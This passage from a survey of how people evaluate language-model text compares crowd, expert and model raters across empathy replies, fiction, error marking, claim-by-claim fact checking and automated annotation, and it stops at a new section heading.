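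The crowd's average was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 components. One supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts marked this as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Of four crowd workers, one agreed with the experts, one thought the reply validated the person's emotions, one thought it showed understanding, and one thought it encouraged the person to say more. The researchers suggest that crowd workers credit the supporter's good intentions instead of judging the words, and if so, a reply with a sympathetic tone would score well regardless of its content.

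Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, a chance-corrected statistic similar to alpha. The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The workers who rated one of the four sets of conversations received an hour of training, but it didn't close the gap.

The experts, however, were three of the paper's authors, and one had trained with another, which probably helped them agree. For one set of conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies on nine components. On six of these, the crowd was closer to their ratings than the experts were (a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the people seeking support may both have given generous scores, which would make them look alike. Still, the experts were measuring how well a reply fit theories of empathy, so a developer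 who wants to know whether users feel heard might reasonably prefer the crowd.

### Trained writers and general readers

Experts and crowds also disagree about fiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American writing programs to imitate famous authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, did the same. The writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific then judged pairs of passages without knowing their source. No writer judged their own work. The writers strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers preferred the AI ones for quality. Agreement on quality (kappa) was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among the general readers.

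In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons for such choices, using the same writers and 131 lay judges. By majority vote, the writers chose the human passage in 82.7% of pairs and the lay judges in 44.0%. Lay judges praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences. The writers discussed narrative voice and characters' motives, and quoted particular lines.

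This difference only partly fits the contrast between form and content. Voice and imagery are largely matters of style, so some of the writers' advantage lay in reading form more closely. Effort may also explain some of the difference, since the writers received $75 for judging ten pairs, while Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their general readers about $15 an hour.

The writers' preference also depended on the model. When the researchers trained GPT-4o further on an author's complete books, the writers chose the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs and the lay judges in 68.9%. The extra training had removed clichés and other habits the writers disliked. Experts can also judge text by its surface form. After learning that they had preferred AI passages, one writer admitted to "looking primarily for just readability".

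Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for the same division across five earlier datasets with 101 raters. For each rater, they trained a small statistical model to predict preferences from measurable features of the stories, then grouped raters whose preferences depended on similar features. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes and changes in emotion. But each dataset had only one kind of rater, so differences between the raters are hard to separate from differences between the stories.

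Crowds are sometimes more consistent than Chakrabarty and colleagues' readers were. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), 96 Prolific workers rated the creativity of 431 stories, with five ratings per story. Their reliability was fair to good, between 0.43 and 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though they varied more than two trained raters did.

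Useful expertise may also have little to do with a profession. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, five people with long experience of writing with language models flagged 92.7% of GPT-4o's articles as machine-written, and only 3.3% of the human ones. Four people without that experience flagged 56.7% and 52.5%, which is close to guessing. The inexperienced group expected people to write more grammatically than machines, while the experienced group knew that the reverse was true. The groups were tiny and the task was detection, but the result supports the idea that much of expertise comes from having read enough machine-written text.

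### When experts disagree

Replacing a crowd with experts helps less if the experts disagree about what is good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists shared a scoring guide, but their reliability on the eight qualities they rated was between 0.087 and 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

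Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so their disagreements weren't careless mistakes. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed the person's culture. Averaging their scores would produce a compromise none of them holds, and hiring more psychiatrists wouldn't settle which approach is right.

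Averaging works better when the disagreement is closer to random. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had counseling experts rate simulated sessions between two AI systems. A single expert's reliability was 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales. The rough estimate for the whole panel's average was 0.79 to 0.84. A study with one expert per text may therefore be no safer than one with several crowd workers.

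Agreement can also be low because the scores barely vary. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of 16 experts had an average correlation of only 0.158, but nearly all of the texts received close to the top mark, so there was little difference for the experts to agree on.

Experts don't always agree with themselves either. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rescore business proposals after about three months. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The sample may have been very small, since the published percentages are all multiples of 12.5%.

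Expert raters seem to agree more when the questions are precise. Two university writing tutors in *iRULER* (2026) scored texts against separate written criteria and reached an alpha of at least 0.80 on each. The three communication experts in Kumar and colleagues' study agreed well on whether a reply offered practical advice (a median kappa of 0.77), which a reader can check by pointing to a sentence. They agreed much less on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29).

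## The case for changing the task: asking crowd workers to mark errors

Dou and colleagues developed Scarecrow, an evaluation method in which crowd workers mark the words that are wrong in a text, and published the final version in 2022. They knew that Clark and colleagues had found such workers couldn't tell GPT-3's writing from a person's, but argued that laypeople can still criticize fluent text if the task makes them read it closely.

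### Marking a paragraph

Each worker read the first sentence of a news article, followed by a paragraph of at least 80 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The paragraph was either the article's real continuation or one written by a language model, and workers didn't know which. They highlighted the smallest stretch of text that contained a problem, sometimes a single word, and labeled it as one of ten error types. They then graded its severity from 1 (almost no effect on quality) to 3 (very difficult to understand) and explained the problem. Workers could mark the same words twice if they saw two problems there.

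The researchers chose the ten types after pilot studies in which 30 workers marked 60 paragraphs. They wanted types that match the errors models make and that an ordinary reader could learn in an hour or two. The last column of the table gives the average number of marks in a sample of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, each read by about ten workers.

| Group | Type | Example | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language errors | Grammar and usage | "emoticons" where the writer meant "emotions" | 126 |
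| | Off-prompt | The prompt announces record growth in China, then the economy shrinks | 167 |
| | Redundant | People "got rid of clutter and clutter-filled spaces" | 115 |
| | Self-contradiction | A mall will furlough staff but won't restrict anyone's hours | 61 |
| | Incoherent | A husband draws a map of cheese toast on the toast | 97 |
| Factual errors | Bad math | £1,000 converts to $18,868 | 9 |
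| | Encyclopedic | An acid is an element in the periodic table | 14 |
| | Commonsense | Almost 100,000 astronauts live high above the South Pole | 39 |
| Reader issues | Needs Google | A named artist is based in Pensacola, Florida | 483 |
| | Technical jargon | "photovoltaic" | 101 |

"Language errors" is a misleading name for the first group, because a text that contradicts itself or ignores its prompt has a content problem. If we set aside the reader issues and count repetition as form, as Clark and colleagues did, about 62% of the error marks concerned content and 20% concerned grammar. Only 25% of the labels concerned content in the explanations that Clark and colleagues sampled from untrained workers. The comparison is rough, since Dou and colleagues' workers chose from a list of eight errors, six of which were about content. But these workers' explanations show that they were following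 the text. One asked how "they" could win a title after losing the final, and another doubted that a Sicilian restaurant would sell Chinese takeout.

In the $40 qualifying course, ten marking exercises were worth 50 of the 100 points, and ten multiple-choice questions were worth 30. The last 20 points came from a full paragraph with seven known errors, and workers needed to find only five of them to get full marks.

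Dou and colleagues paid workers $3.50 per paragraph, aiming for at least $15 an hour. At the median reading time of 212 seconds, the rate was about $59 an hour. Ten workers read each paragraph because the pilots had shown that a single worker had only a low to moderate chance of noticing a given error. The researchers collected about 13,000 readings of 1,300 paragraphs, with more than 41,000 marks. At $3.50 each, the readings alone cost roughly $45,700.

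### Span coverage

To compare models, the researchers used span coverage, the average share of a paragraph's tokens that workers marked with a given type of error. They calculated this share for each reading before averaging, and counted a reading without marks as zero.

This invented paragraph has 20 words: "The bakery opened in 1990 and turned ten in 1995. Its 500 ovens bake bread nightly for the whole street." Worker A marks "turned ten in 1995" as bad math and "500 ovens" as a commonsense error. Worker B marks only "ten", as bad math.

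| | Bad math | Commonsense | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 4/20 = 20% | 2/20 = 10% | 30% |
| Worker B | 1/20 = 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Span coverage (average) | 12.5% | 5% | 17.5% |

Both workers caught the arithmetic mistake, but A's mark counts four times as much because A highlighted more of the sentence. The measure also gives little weight to false facts, since a wrong date takes up one word while an off-topic passage can run for several sentences. Words that a worker marks twice count twice, so the total can exceed 100%.

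### What an overall score would have hidden

Dou and colleagues compared human text with text from four models. GPT-2 Small has 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Grover is the same size as GPT-2 XL, but its developers trained it on news.

Larger models made fewer encyclopedic, commonsense and incoherent errors, as did models trained on news. Off-prompt, bad math and grammar errors did not fall further with GPT-3. An overall score for each model might show a developer that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but not that its common sense had improved while its arithmetic had not.

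Redundancy and self-contradiction rose in the medium or large models and fell again in human text. GPT-2 Small seldom contradicted itself, and the researchers think this is because its text was too incoherent to contain a claim that later sentences could contradict. GPT-2 Small repeated words, as in "starting to start", while GPT-3 repeated itself less often but at greater length. In one paragraph, GPT-3 kept rephrasing the same advice about productivity.

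The settings used to generate the text mattered as much as the model. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and the developer chooses a rule for picking one. The strictest rule always takes the word with the highest score, while looser rules pick at random from the likelier words. The developer can also add a frequency penalty, which lowers a word's score each time the word appears:

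new score = old score − α × (number of times the word has already appeared)

The researchers tried 14 combinations of these settings with GPT-3. Under the strictest rule with no penalty (α = 0), GPT-3 did worse than GPT-2 XL, a model less than a hundredth of its size. With the same rule and a full penalty (α = 1), its text received about as few error marks as human text.

Looser sampling rules made GPT-3 more likely to stray from its prompt and less likely to repeat itself. They reduced errors overall when there was no repetition penalty, but increased them when the penalty had already removed much of the repetition. A researcher who tests two models at only one setting each could easily mistake a difference in settings for a difference in ability.

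### Claims that workers couldn't check

The "Needs Google" label marks a claim that a reader would have to look up. Dou and colleagues told workers not to look claims up themselves, because their job was to classify problems rather than check facts. Workers marked a claim as "Encyclopedic" if they knew it was false and as "Needs Google" if they couldn't tell, so "Needs Google" covers both true and false claims.

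In the GPT-3 samples, workers made about 36 "Needs Google" marks for every encyclopedic one. They also used the label most on human-written news, which is full of names, dates and figures. The number of these marks therefore depends more on how specific a text is than on how accurate it is, and a model that wrote only generalities would get very few. A careful worker who wasn't a church historian would probably give this label to GPT-3's false account of a Methodist split in 1968, which fooled most of Brown and colleagues' readers. The label is more useful than a high score for fluency, but someone still has to check the claim.

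### Agreement on individual marks

Dou and colleagues reported high values of Krippendorff's alpha for their marks, but other figures in the same paper look much weaker. In the table below, "second marker" is the share of marked words that at least two workers marked with the same error type. The last two columns compare one worker with the other nine. Precision is the share of that worker's marked words that at least one of the nine also marked, and recall is the share of the nine's combined marked words that the one worker also marked.

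| Type | Published alpha | Second marker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-prompt | 0.71 | 61% | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Incoherent | 0.73 | 49% | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Redundant | 0.88 | 38% | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Grammar and usage | 0.72 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Bad math | 0.99 | 30% | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.87 | 26% | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Commonsense | 0.88 | 20% | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.98 | 12% | 0.22 | 0.03 |

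The alphas are high partly because most words have no mark. In *SNaC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) also found that the published figures weren't corrected for chance agreement. They recalculated alpha with the correction for three randomly chosen workers and got an average of 0.14, with 0.05 for the five lowest error types.

Dou and colleagues describe each worker as having high precision and low recall, meaning that the worker misses many errors but is usually right about the ones they mark. This description fits redundant and off-prompt text, but not commonsense and encyclopedic errors, where none of the other nine workers marked about four in five of the words a worker had marked. A lone mark can still be correct, because only one reader in ten may know the fact, but a researcher can't tell whether it is correct by counting marks.

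Later studies have also found that people mark different words in the same text. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups marked 176 and 154 errors in the same summaries. The F1 score between the groups, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.34 if any overlap counted and 0.20 if the type of error had to match too. For translations, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an F1 of at most 0.51 between rounds of human marking. Annotators agreed less on minor errors than on major ones, and in near-perfect translations they often disagreed about whether a small flaw was an error.

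Averages over many paragraphs are steadier. Dou and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs and measured how much the error counts varied. The standard deviation was 14% of the average for off-prompt errors, 29% for encyclopedic errors and 45% for bad math. A sample of 50 paragraphs, which costs about $1,750, therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how often a model strays from its prompt, but a poor estimate of how often it makes factual or math errors.

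### False alarms and missed errors

Crowd workers marked about as few errors in text from GPT-3's best setting as in human text. Dou and colleagues doubted that this meant a 2020 model wrote news paragraphs as free of errors as published ones, although the authorship studies might suggest something close to that. They sampled 160 marks at random, ten of each error type for GPT-3 and ten of each for human text, and one of them read each passage carefully to decide whether the error was real.

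They estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were legitimate, compared with 9% on the human text. The human figure excludes marks on links and advertisements left in the middle of articles when software copied them from the web. If the two texts drew similar numbers of marks, GPT-3's had about five times as many real errors. The estimate is rough, because it depends on one person's judgment and a small sample. But it weakens the claim that crowd workers can do this job alone, since their totals were similar for two very different texts and an expert had to judge which marks were legitimate.

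People who expect to find errors may mark something even in good writing. The 9% also means researchers can't simply subtract the marks on human text as a baseline, since the share of false alarms changes with the quality of the text. Dou and colleagues suspect that workers' marks were more reliable on GPT-2's text than on GPT-3's, though they didn't check.

Crowd workers who are asked to mark errors also miss many of them. The workers in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) passed a test with three real tasks before they looked for factual errors in news summaries. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues later rechecked some of the same summaries in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025). A language model suggested possible errors, and the researchers judged each suggestion themselves. They found errors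 in 128 of the 500 summaries that the workers had labeled consistent with their articles. Across all the summaries they kept, this raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131.

Medical training doesn't solve this problem. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers check chatbot answers to health questions section by section. Their alpha on whether a section contained an error was 0.15. Other reviewers, including medical experts, then judged the sections where an annotator or a language model had suspected an error, and they often confirmed errors that the first annotators had missed. But these reviewers also had trouble agreeing. Pairs of them gave the same answer 81% of the time because they called nearly everything an error, and their alpha was only 0.05.

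### Did the task make the difference?

Dou and colleagues' study differed from Clark and colleagues' in much more than the task. Dou and colleagues trained their workers, paid them 14 times as much per passage, and had ten of them read each passage. A fair test of the task would compare overall ratings with error marking, using the same kind of workers with the same pay and training. Scarecrow made no such comparison, so it shows that trained laypeople can find many content errors in fluent text, but not how much marking errors helped them do so.

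Goyal and colleagues came closer to that comparison. They studied long summaries of books and films, including book summaries by a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to summarize books. When three experienced Mechanical Turk workers rated the coherence of whole book summaries from 1 to 5, alpha was 0.19. The researchers then had workers go through summaries a few sentences at a time and mark specific faults, such as a character who appears without an introduction. Alpha was 0.59 for whether a sentence contained a coherence error and 0.69 for whether a short segment did.

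The improvement is large, but the task wasn't the only change here either. The workers who marked errors first received individual feedback and examples of expert marking. They also made yes-or-no judgments about a few sentences, which should be easier to agree on than a five-point score for more than 500 words. Agreement on which words to mark varied widely, from an alpha of 0.69 for characters without an introduction, which are easy to notice, to 0.13 for inconsistencies, which a reader can find only by comparing two parts of the summary. Three of the paper's authors reached only 0.18 on inconsistencies, so more training might not help much.

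Goyal and colleagues also compared each worker's overall coherence score with the errors that worker had marked in the summary. The score correlated negatively with both kinds of error, but more strongly with language errors, such as bad grammar (−0.34), than with coherence errors (−0.26). Abrupt changes of scene hardly affected it. The gap is modest, but lack of skill can't explain it, because the workers had found the coherence errors themselves. They gave those errors less weight when they had to rate the whole summary with one score.

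Marking errors can also improve the overall scores that evaluators give. In Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues' *Error Span Annotation* (2024), translators and bilingual speakers marked major and minor errors in English-to-German translations, then scored each passage from 0 to 100. The researchers used an earlier, very careful evaluation by specialists as the standard. The new scores matched its ordering for 74 of 78 pairs of translation systems, more than scores given without marking did. The human translation was alone in the top group in the specialists' evaluation, but in the second group when evaluators scored without marking. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that scores given without marking were more sensitive to fluency and style.

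The marks were less dependable. One group of raters made more than twice as many marks per passage as the other, and scores calculated from the marks ranked the systems less well than the raters' own final scores. This suggests that marking helped mainly by making raters read closely before scoring. But the raters who scored without marking came from an earlier evaluation, so differences between them and the raters who marked errors may account for some of the gain. *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?* (2023) similarly had annotators use Scarecrow to mark errors in texts by GPT-J, an open model, and then give each text one to five stars.

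Telling raters which errors to look for isn't enough. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) asked crowd workers whether responses from several chatbots contained particular errors, including factual errors and misstatements of the request. The workers reported fewer of both than the researchers found when they carefully checked 300 examples for each error type. They missed more when a response sounded confident. Inattention wasn't the main cause, since more than 97% of the time workers gave lower ratings to responses that belonged to a different request. But they also marked these responses as less factual, even though the instructions asked whether a response was true regardless of the request, apparently because a bad impression in one respect affected their answers about another. The workers only had to answer yes or no about the whole response, so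 they never had to find the words that were wrong.

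## Checking summaries, dialogues and facts unit by unit

The workers in Dou and colleagues' study had to find the errors in a paragraph by themselves, and each worker missed many. Researchers who evaluate summaries, chatbots and biographies have often narrowed the task by dividing the text into small units, such as clauses, replies or single facts, and asking raters the same question about each one.

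### One false claim, scored two ways

Suppose a model writes this summary of a news article: "The library reopened on Monday after a two-year renovation. The work cost £3 million and added a children's room. The council paid for all of it. Members can now borrow laptops and cameras." According to the article, a charity paid half the cost, so the third sentence is wrong. The article supports the other three.

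Three raters score the summary's overall accuracy from 1 to 5. A researcher then splits the summary into seven claims, and the same raters check each claim against the article.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| "The council paid for all of it" | supported | not supported | not supported |
| The other six claims | supported | supported | supported |
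| Share of claims supported | 100% | 86% | 86% |

Rater A missed the error. B and C both noticed it, but B thought it was minor and C thought it spoiled the summary. Someone who sees only their ratings of 5, 4 and 2 can't tell whether the raters disagreed about the facts or about how much the error mattered. Their answers about individual claims show that they disagree on one fact, which anyone can check in the article.

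Scoring by claim also limits how far apart the raters' scores can be. If we convert the overall ratings to a 100-point scale, A and C are 75 points apart. Their claim scores are only 14 points apart, although neither rater has changed their mind. Some of the extra agreement that unit scores produce therefore comes from how the scores are calculated.

### Agreement on the same texts

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) offers the fairest comparison of the two approaches, because the same pool of Mechanical Turk workers did both tasks. The researchers split human-written reference summaries of news articles into short facts, called atomic content units. Workers who had passed a test then checked whether each fact appeared in a model's summary, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75. When workers from this pool rated how similar whole summaries were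 to the reference on a scale from 1 to 5, alpha was 0.27. The researchers calculated the 0.75 on individual facts, so averaging can't explain the difference.

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tried the idea on longer texts with more specialized raters. They hired freelancers with experience in writing or biomedical research to judge 120 summaries of science fiction stories and medical papers, most of them over 200 words long. Three freelancers judged whether each clause was faithful to the source. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between raters was 7.8 points for the clause-based scores and 14.0 for overall ratings. Part of the difference comes from the arithmetic described above. The difference was largest for the stories, where the overall ratings also came from an earlier study with different raters. Despite the extra noise, the overall ratings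 ranked the summarization systems in the same order of faithfulness as the clause-based scores.

A smaller unit may not help if the question stays vague. For *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots. Workers from an annotation company labeled each chatbot reply for 16 behaviors, such as contradicting itself or ignoring the user. Workers also rated qualities such as consistency from 1 to 5, both for single replies and for whole conversations. They agreed more on most behaviors than on most ratings, even ratings of single replies. Deciding what a 3 for consistency means is as hard for one reply as for thirty. Training may explain some of the difference, because workers had to pass practice conversations with feedback before labeling behaviors.

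The behavior labels also distinguished between the chatbots better. Labels for self-contradiction showed a statistically significant difference in five of the six pairs of chatbots, compared with two pairs for consistency ratings of whole conversations and one for pairwise preferences.

Crowd workers can come close to an expert when they check a summary sentence by sentence. In Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov's *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), three trained Mechanical Turk workers decided whether each sentence of a news summary was faithful to the article, then chose among seven types of error. The workers agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58), but their majority answer agreed almost perfectly with an expert's (0.86). In an earlier study that the researchers used for comparison, three crowd workers had reached 0.65 with experts. However,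 the 2021 study had only one expert, and its workers agreed much less about the type of error (0.39, even on sentences that all three had called wrong). The researchers also tried overall ratings in a pilot but dropped them, partly because agreement was lower.

### What the overall ratings missed

Liu and colleagues found strong evidence that workers can ignore content when they give overall ratings. Some workers rated summaries without seeing the article, so they could judge how a summary read but not whether it covered the article's important points. Other workers saw the article and rated that coverage. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.93 across twelve summarization systems, and both groups gave higher ratings to longer summaries.

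A follow-up with four workers suggests the same thing. Workers' ratings of summaries with the article correlated more strongly with their own ratings without it (0.40) than with other workers' ratings with it (0.19).

The methods also disagreed about a 2022 version of GPT-3. It received the highest overall rating for covering the article, 3.76, but its summaries contained only 27% of the reference facts. BRIO, a smaller summarization model, scored 3.49 and included 43%. This result is harder to interpret, because GPT-3 may have picked other facts that were just as important. The raters gave the human-written reference summaries the lowest score, 2.94, so they evidently didn't share the reference writers' idea of a good summary.

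In the chatbot study, the students rated each conversation they had taken part in. Common-sense errors, which appeared in about 15% to 20% of replies, were among the best predictors of a low rating. False statements about specialist or encyclopedic topics were a poor predictor. The students may not have recognized them, but some chatbots also made few such errors, and one made them in fewer than 1% of its replies.

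Pagnoni and colleagues found that progress on one type of error can hide a lack of progress on another. Two pretrained models, BERTSum and BART, made factual errors in 23% and 27% of their news summaries, compared with 62% for an older system. They improved mainly on mistakes within a single statement, such as a wrong name. Unclear pronouns and false links between statements made up a larger share of their remaining errors.

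### Counting false claims

In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had workers check whole basketball reports, which models had written from game statistics, for false statements. As in Scarecrow, workers mark the wrong words, but they check only accuracy, can look up what happened in the game, and must supply corrections.

Eighteen Mechanical Turk workers took the entrance test, which required them to find 70% of the known errors in a story. Ten made no effort, and four others failed. Three of those who passed, all regular basketball players or viewers, went on to mark 21 stories averaging 289 words. They found 418 errors, about 20 per story. In 57% of cases, all three workers marked the error and gave it the same type. When only two marked an error, the third had usually simply overlooked it.

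Developers had been using an automatic accuracy score, and published systems had scored above 90% on it. When Thomson and Reiter checked an extended version of this score against the workers' marks, it had detected only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, broke biographies into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. A language model proposed the facts, and freelancers corrected them. Other freelancers then checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports:

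FActScore = supported facts / all facts in the text

The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. Its accuracy fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems in the study also became less accurate toward the end of a biography, so a rater who checked the opening and skimmed the rest would have overestimated their accuracy.

In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences contained both true and false facts, which is a reason to use units smaller than a sentence. PerplexityAI, which searches the web, attached a citation to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so raters could not have judged a sentence's accuracy by whether it had a citation.

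Neither Thomson and Reiter nor Min and colleagues collected overall human ratings of the same texts, so their counts show how many errors careful checkers can find, but not how many of those errors would have affected an overall rating.

### What unit checking costs

The table compares the six methods. The agreement figures use different statistics, so they are comparable within a row but not between rows.

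| Method | Unit | Raters | Agreement by unit | Agreement on overall ratings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Fact from a reference text | Tested crowd workers | Alpha 0.75 | Alpha 0.22 to 0.35 | Over 150 hours of researchers' time |
| Krishna and colleagues | Clause | Experienced freelancers | Standard deviation 7.8 | Standard deviation 14.0 | Roughly $0.20 per judgment |
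| Finch and colleagues | Chatbot reply | Annotation company workers | Higher for most labels | Lower for most ratings | 15.2 minutes per conversation, against 2.8 for overall ratings |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Sentence | Trained crowd workers | Kappa 0.58 | Lower in a pilot | 50% above the average US minimum wage |
| Thomson and Reiter | Marked words | Tested crowd workers | Kappa 0.79 | Not collected | About $30 per story |
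| Min and colleagues | Single fact | Freelancers | 88% to 96% identical answers | Not collected | $4 per biography |

The $0.20 figure is an estimate based on a median of 41 seconds per clause and pay of $15 to $20 an hour. Each clause needs several raters, who also have to know the source, which ran to about 5,000 words for the stories. Krishna and colleagues tried to save time by highlighting the passages most relevant to each clause, but most raters said they still had to read the whole source. They were right 92% of the time with highlights and 93% without.

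Checking only half of the clauses worked better. Scores from a random half ranked the summaries much as the full set did (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), although the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%. Checking a sample suits texts with many errors. The library summary has one false claim among seven, and a rater who checks three at random has only a 43% chance of seeing it.

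### What falls between the units

Now suppose the article's main news was that the library will close again in March because of a leaking roof. The summary omits this but still scores 86%, because only the facts it includes are checked. Min and colleagues give a real example, a biography of Mary I of England. Its facts are almost all accurate, but it never explains how Mary returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model can even raise its score by leaving out whatever it is unsure about.

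Liu and colleagues took the units from a reference text, so their raters looked only for facts that should be there. They would notice that the roof was missing but would not mark the summary down for the false claim about the council. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which covers summaries of conversations, instead adds a separate error type for a turn that the summary has missed.

True statements can also create errors when they are combined. In an example from Thomson and Reiter, a report gives the points total of a Memphis Grizzlies player, then continues, "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". The number is right, but Thomas played for the other team, and the sentence is misleading only because it follows one about a Grizzlies player. A rater who saw the facts one at a time would have no reason to object. Thomson and Reiter have a label for such context errors, and Pagnoni and colleagues showed raters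 the whole summary around each sentence.

Severity is the hardest of these problems to solve. The scores in *LongEval* and FActScore count every unit equally, so a mistake about who paid £3 million counts the same as a mistake about cameras. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open version of FActScore, keeps this rule. Krishna and colleagues discuss giving more weight to facts that several human-written summaries mention, but point out that importance also depends on the reader. Raters B and C in the example disagreed about importance. Weighting every unit equally replaces each rater's judgment with the researcher's rule without settling their disagreement.

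### Language models as annotators

Because this work is slow and expensive, researchers increasingly give it to language models. Min and colleagues had a model retrieve Wikipedia passages and judge each fact. With the best set-up for each system, the estimated score was within two percentage points of the human one. The model's judgments of single facts were less dependable than the overall score, because mistakes in both directions cancel out in an average.

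In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues asked six language models to mark errors in reports generated from data such as weather forecasts, and compared their annotations with those of crowd workers who had passed a test. Marking 1,000 reports cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with o3-mini, an OpenAI model. The best models agreed with the workers about as well as the workers agreed with each other.

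That standard was low. In samples the researchers checked, they judged 49.5% of the models' marks fully correct (a figure that includes a second task, spotting propaganda techniques) and 45.3% of the workers'. The models often noticed a real problem but gave it the wrong label. They also objected to harmless details, such as rounded numbers, and sometimes misread the data. Even the models' correct marks overlapped little with the workers' marks, so agreement with people is a poor measure of a model's skill at this task. Kasner and colleagues suggest that models could mark a text first and people could then correct the marks. They also warn that marking words is unsuited to judging omissions or overall style.

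Some of the inconsistency comes from how people give models the task. A language model has no built-in way to mark part of a text, so researchers ask it to copy the wrong words, give their position, or repeat the text with tags around them. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) found in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that tagging was the most reliable of these methods.

Newer models can be very good at detecting errors. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a panel of models including GPT-5.5 checked 500 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, and flagged 97.4% of those the author had judged faulty. But about a third of its flags were on translations that the author considered valid. The panel's mistakes were mostly acceptable variations that it called minor errors, and people other than this one author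 may judge some of those cases differently.

Models do worse on rare types of error. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* reports that one model matched human agreement on mistranslations and another did so on grammar, but for most other types of error, people agreed with each other more than with the models.

*JuICE* (2026) tested models on errors that require local knowledge to recognize. Native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh examined 1,050 model-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice. One story set in Indonesia described jasmine as a pleasant smell of the city, though many Indonesians associate it with funerals. Such a sentence contains no false facts, but a local reader would find it odd.

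Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models tested as judges, reached an F1 of 0.51 against the errors that the native speakers had confirmed. The six strongest judges found 36% to 72% of ordinary language mistakes and 38% to 69% of false statements about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of the places where a response lacked essential cultural context. The judges therefore had more trouble with errors that nobody can look up than with culture as such. Checking claims against Wikipedia, as FActScore does, reached an F1 of only 0.20.

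These scores may overstate how well some of the models detect errors, because earlier versions of Gemini and GPT had proposed some of the errors in the answer key. No model detected more than 48% of the errors that people had found. Definitions and examples of each error type helped a little. With them, Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, detected a share of the subtle errors that was 6.8 percentage points higher, but more of its marks were wrong.

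## The case against the practice as a whole: what surveys of human evaluation found

When a paper doesn't explain what its raters judged or how, nobody can interpret its scores, even if the raters were English teachers or crowd workers trained to check single claims. Critics of the practice as a whole consider this the main problem with human evaluation. They argue that better raters won't help much until researchers define what they are measuring and report how they measured it. Most of their evidence comes from published papers rather than new ratings.

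### One name, many meanings

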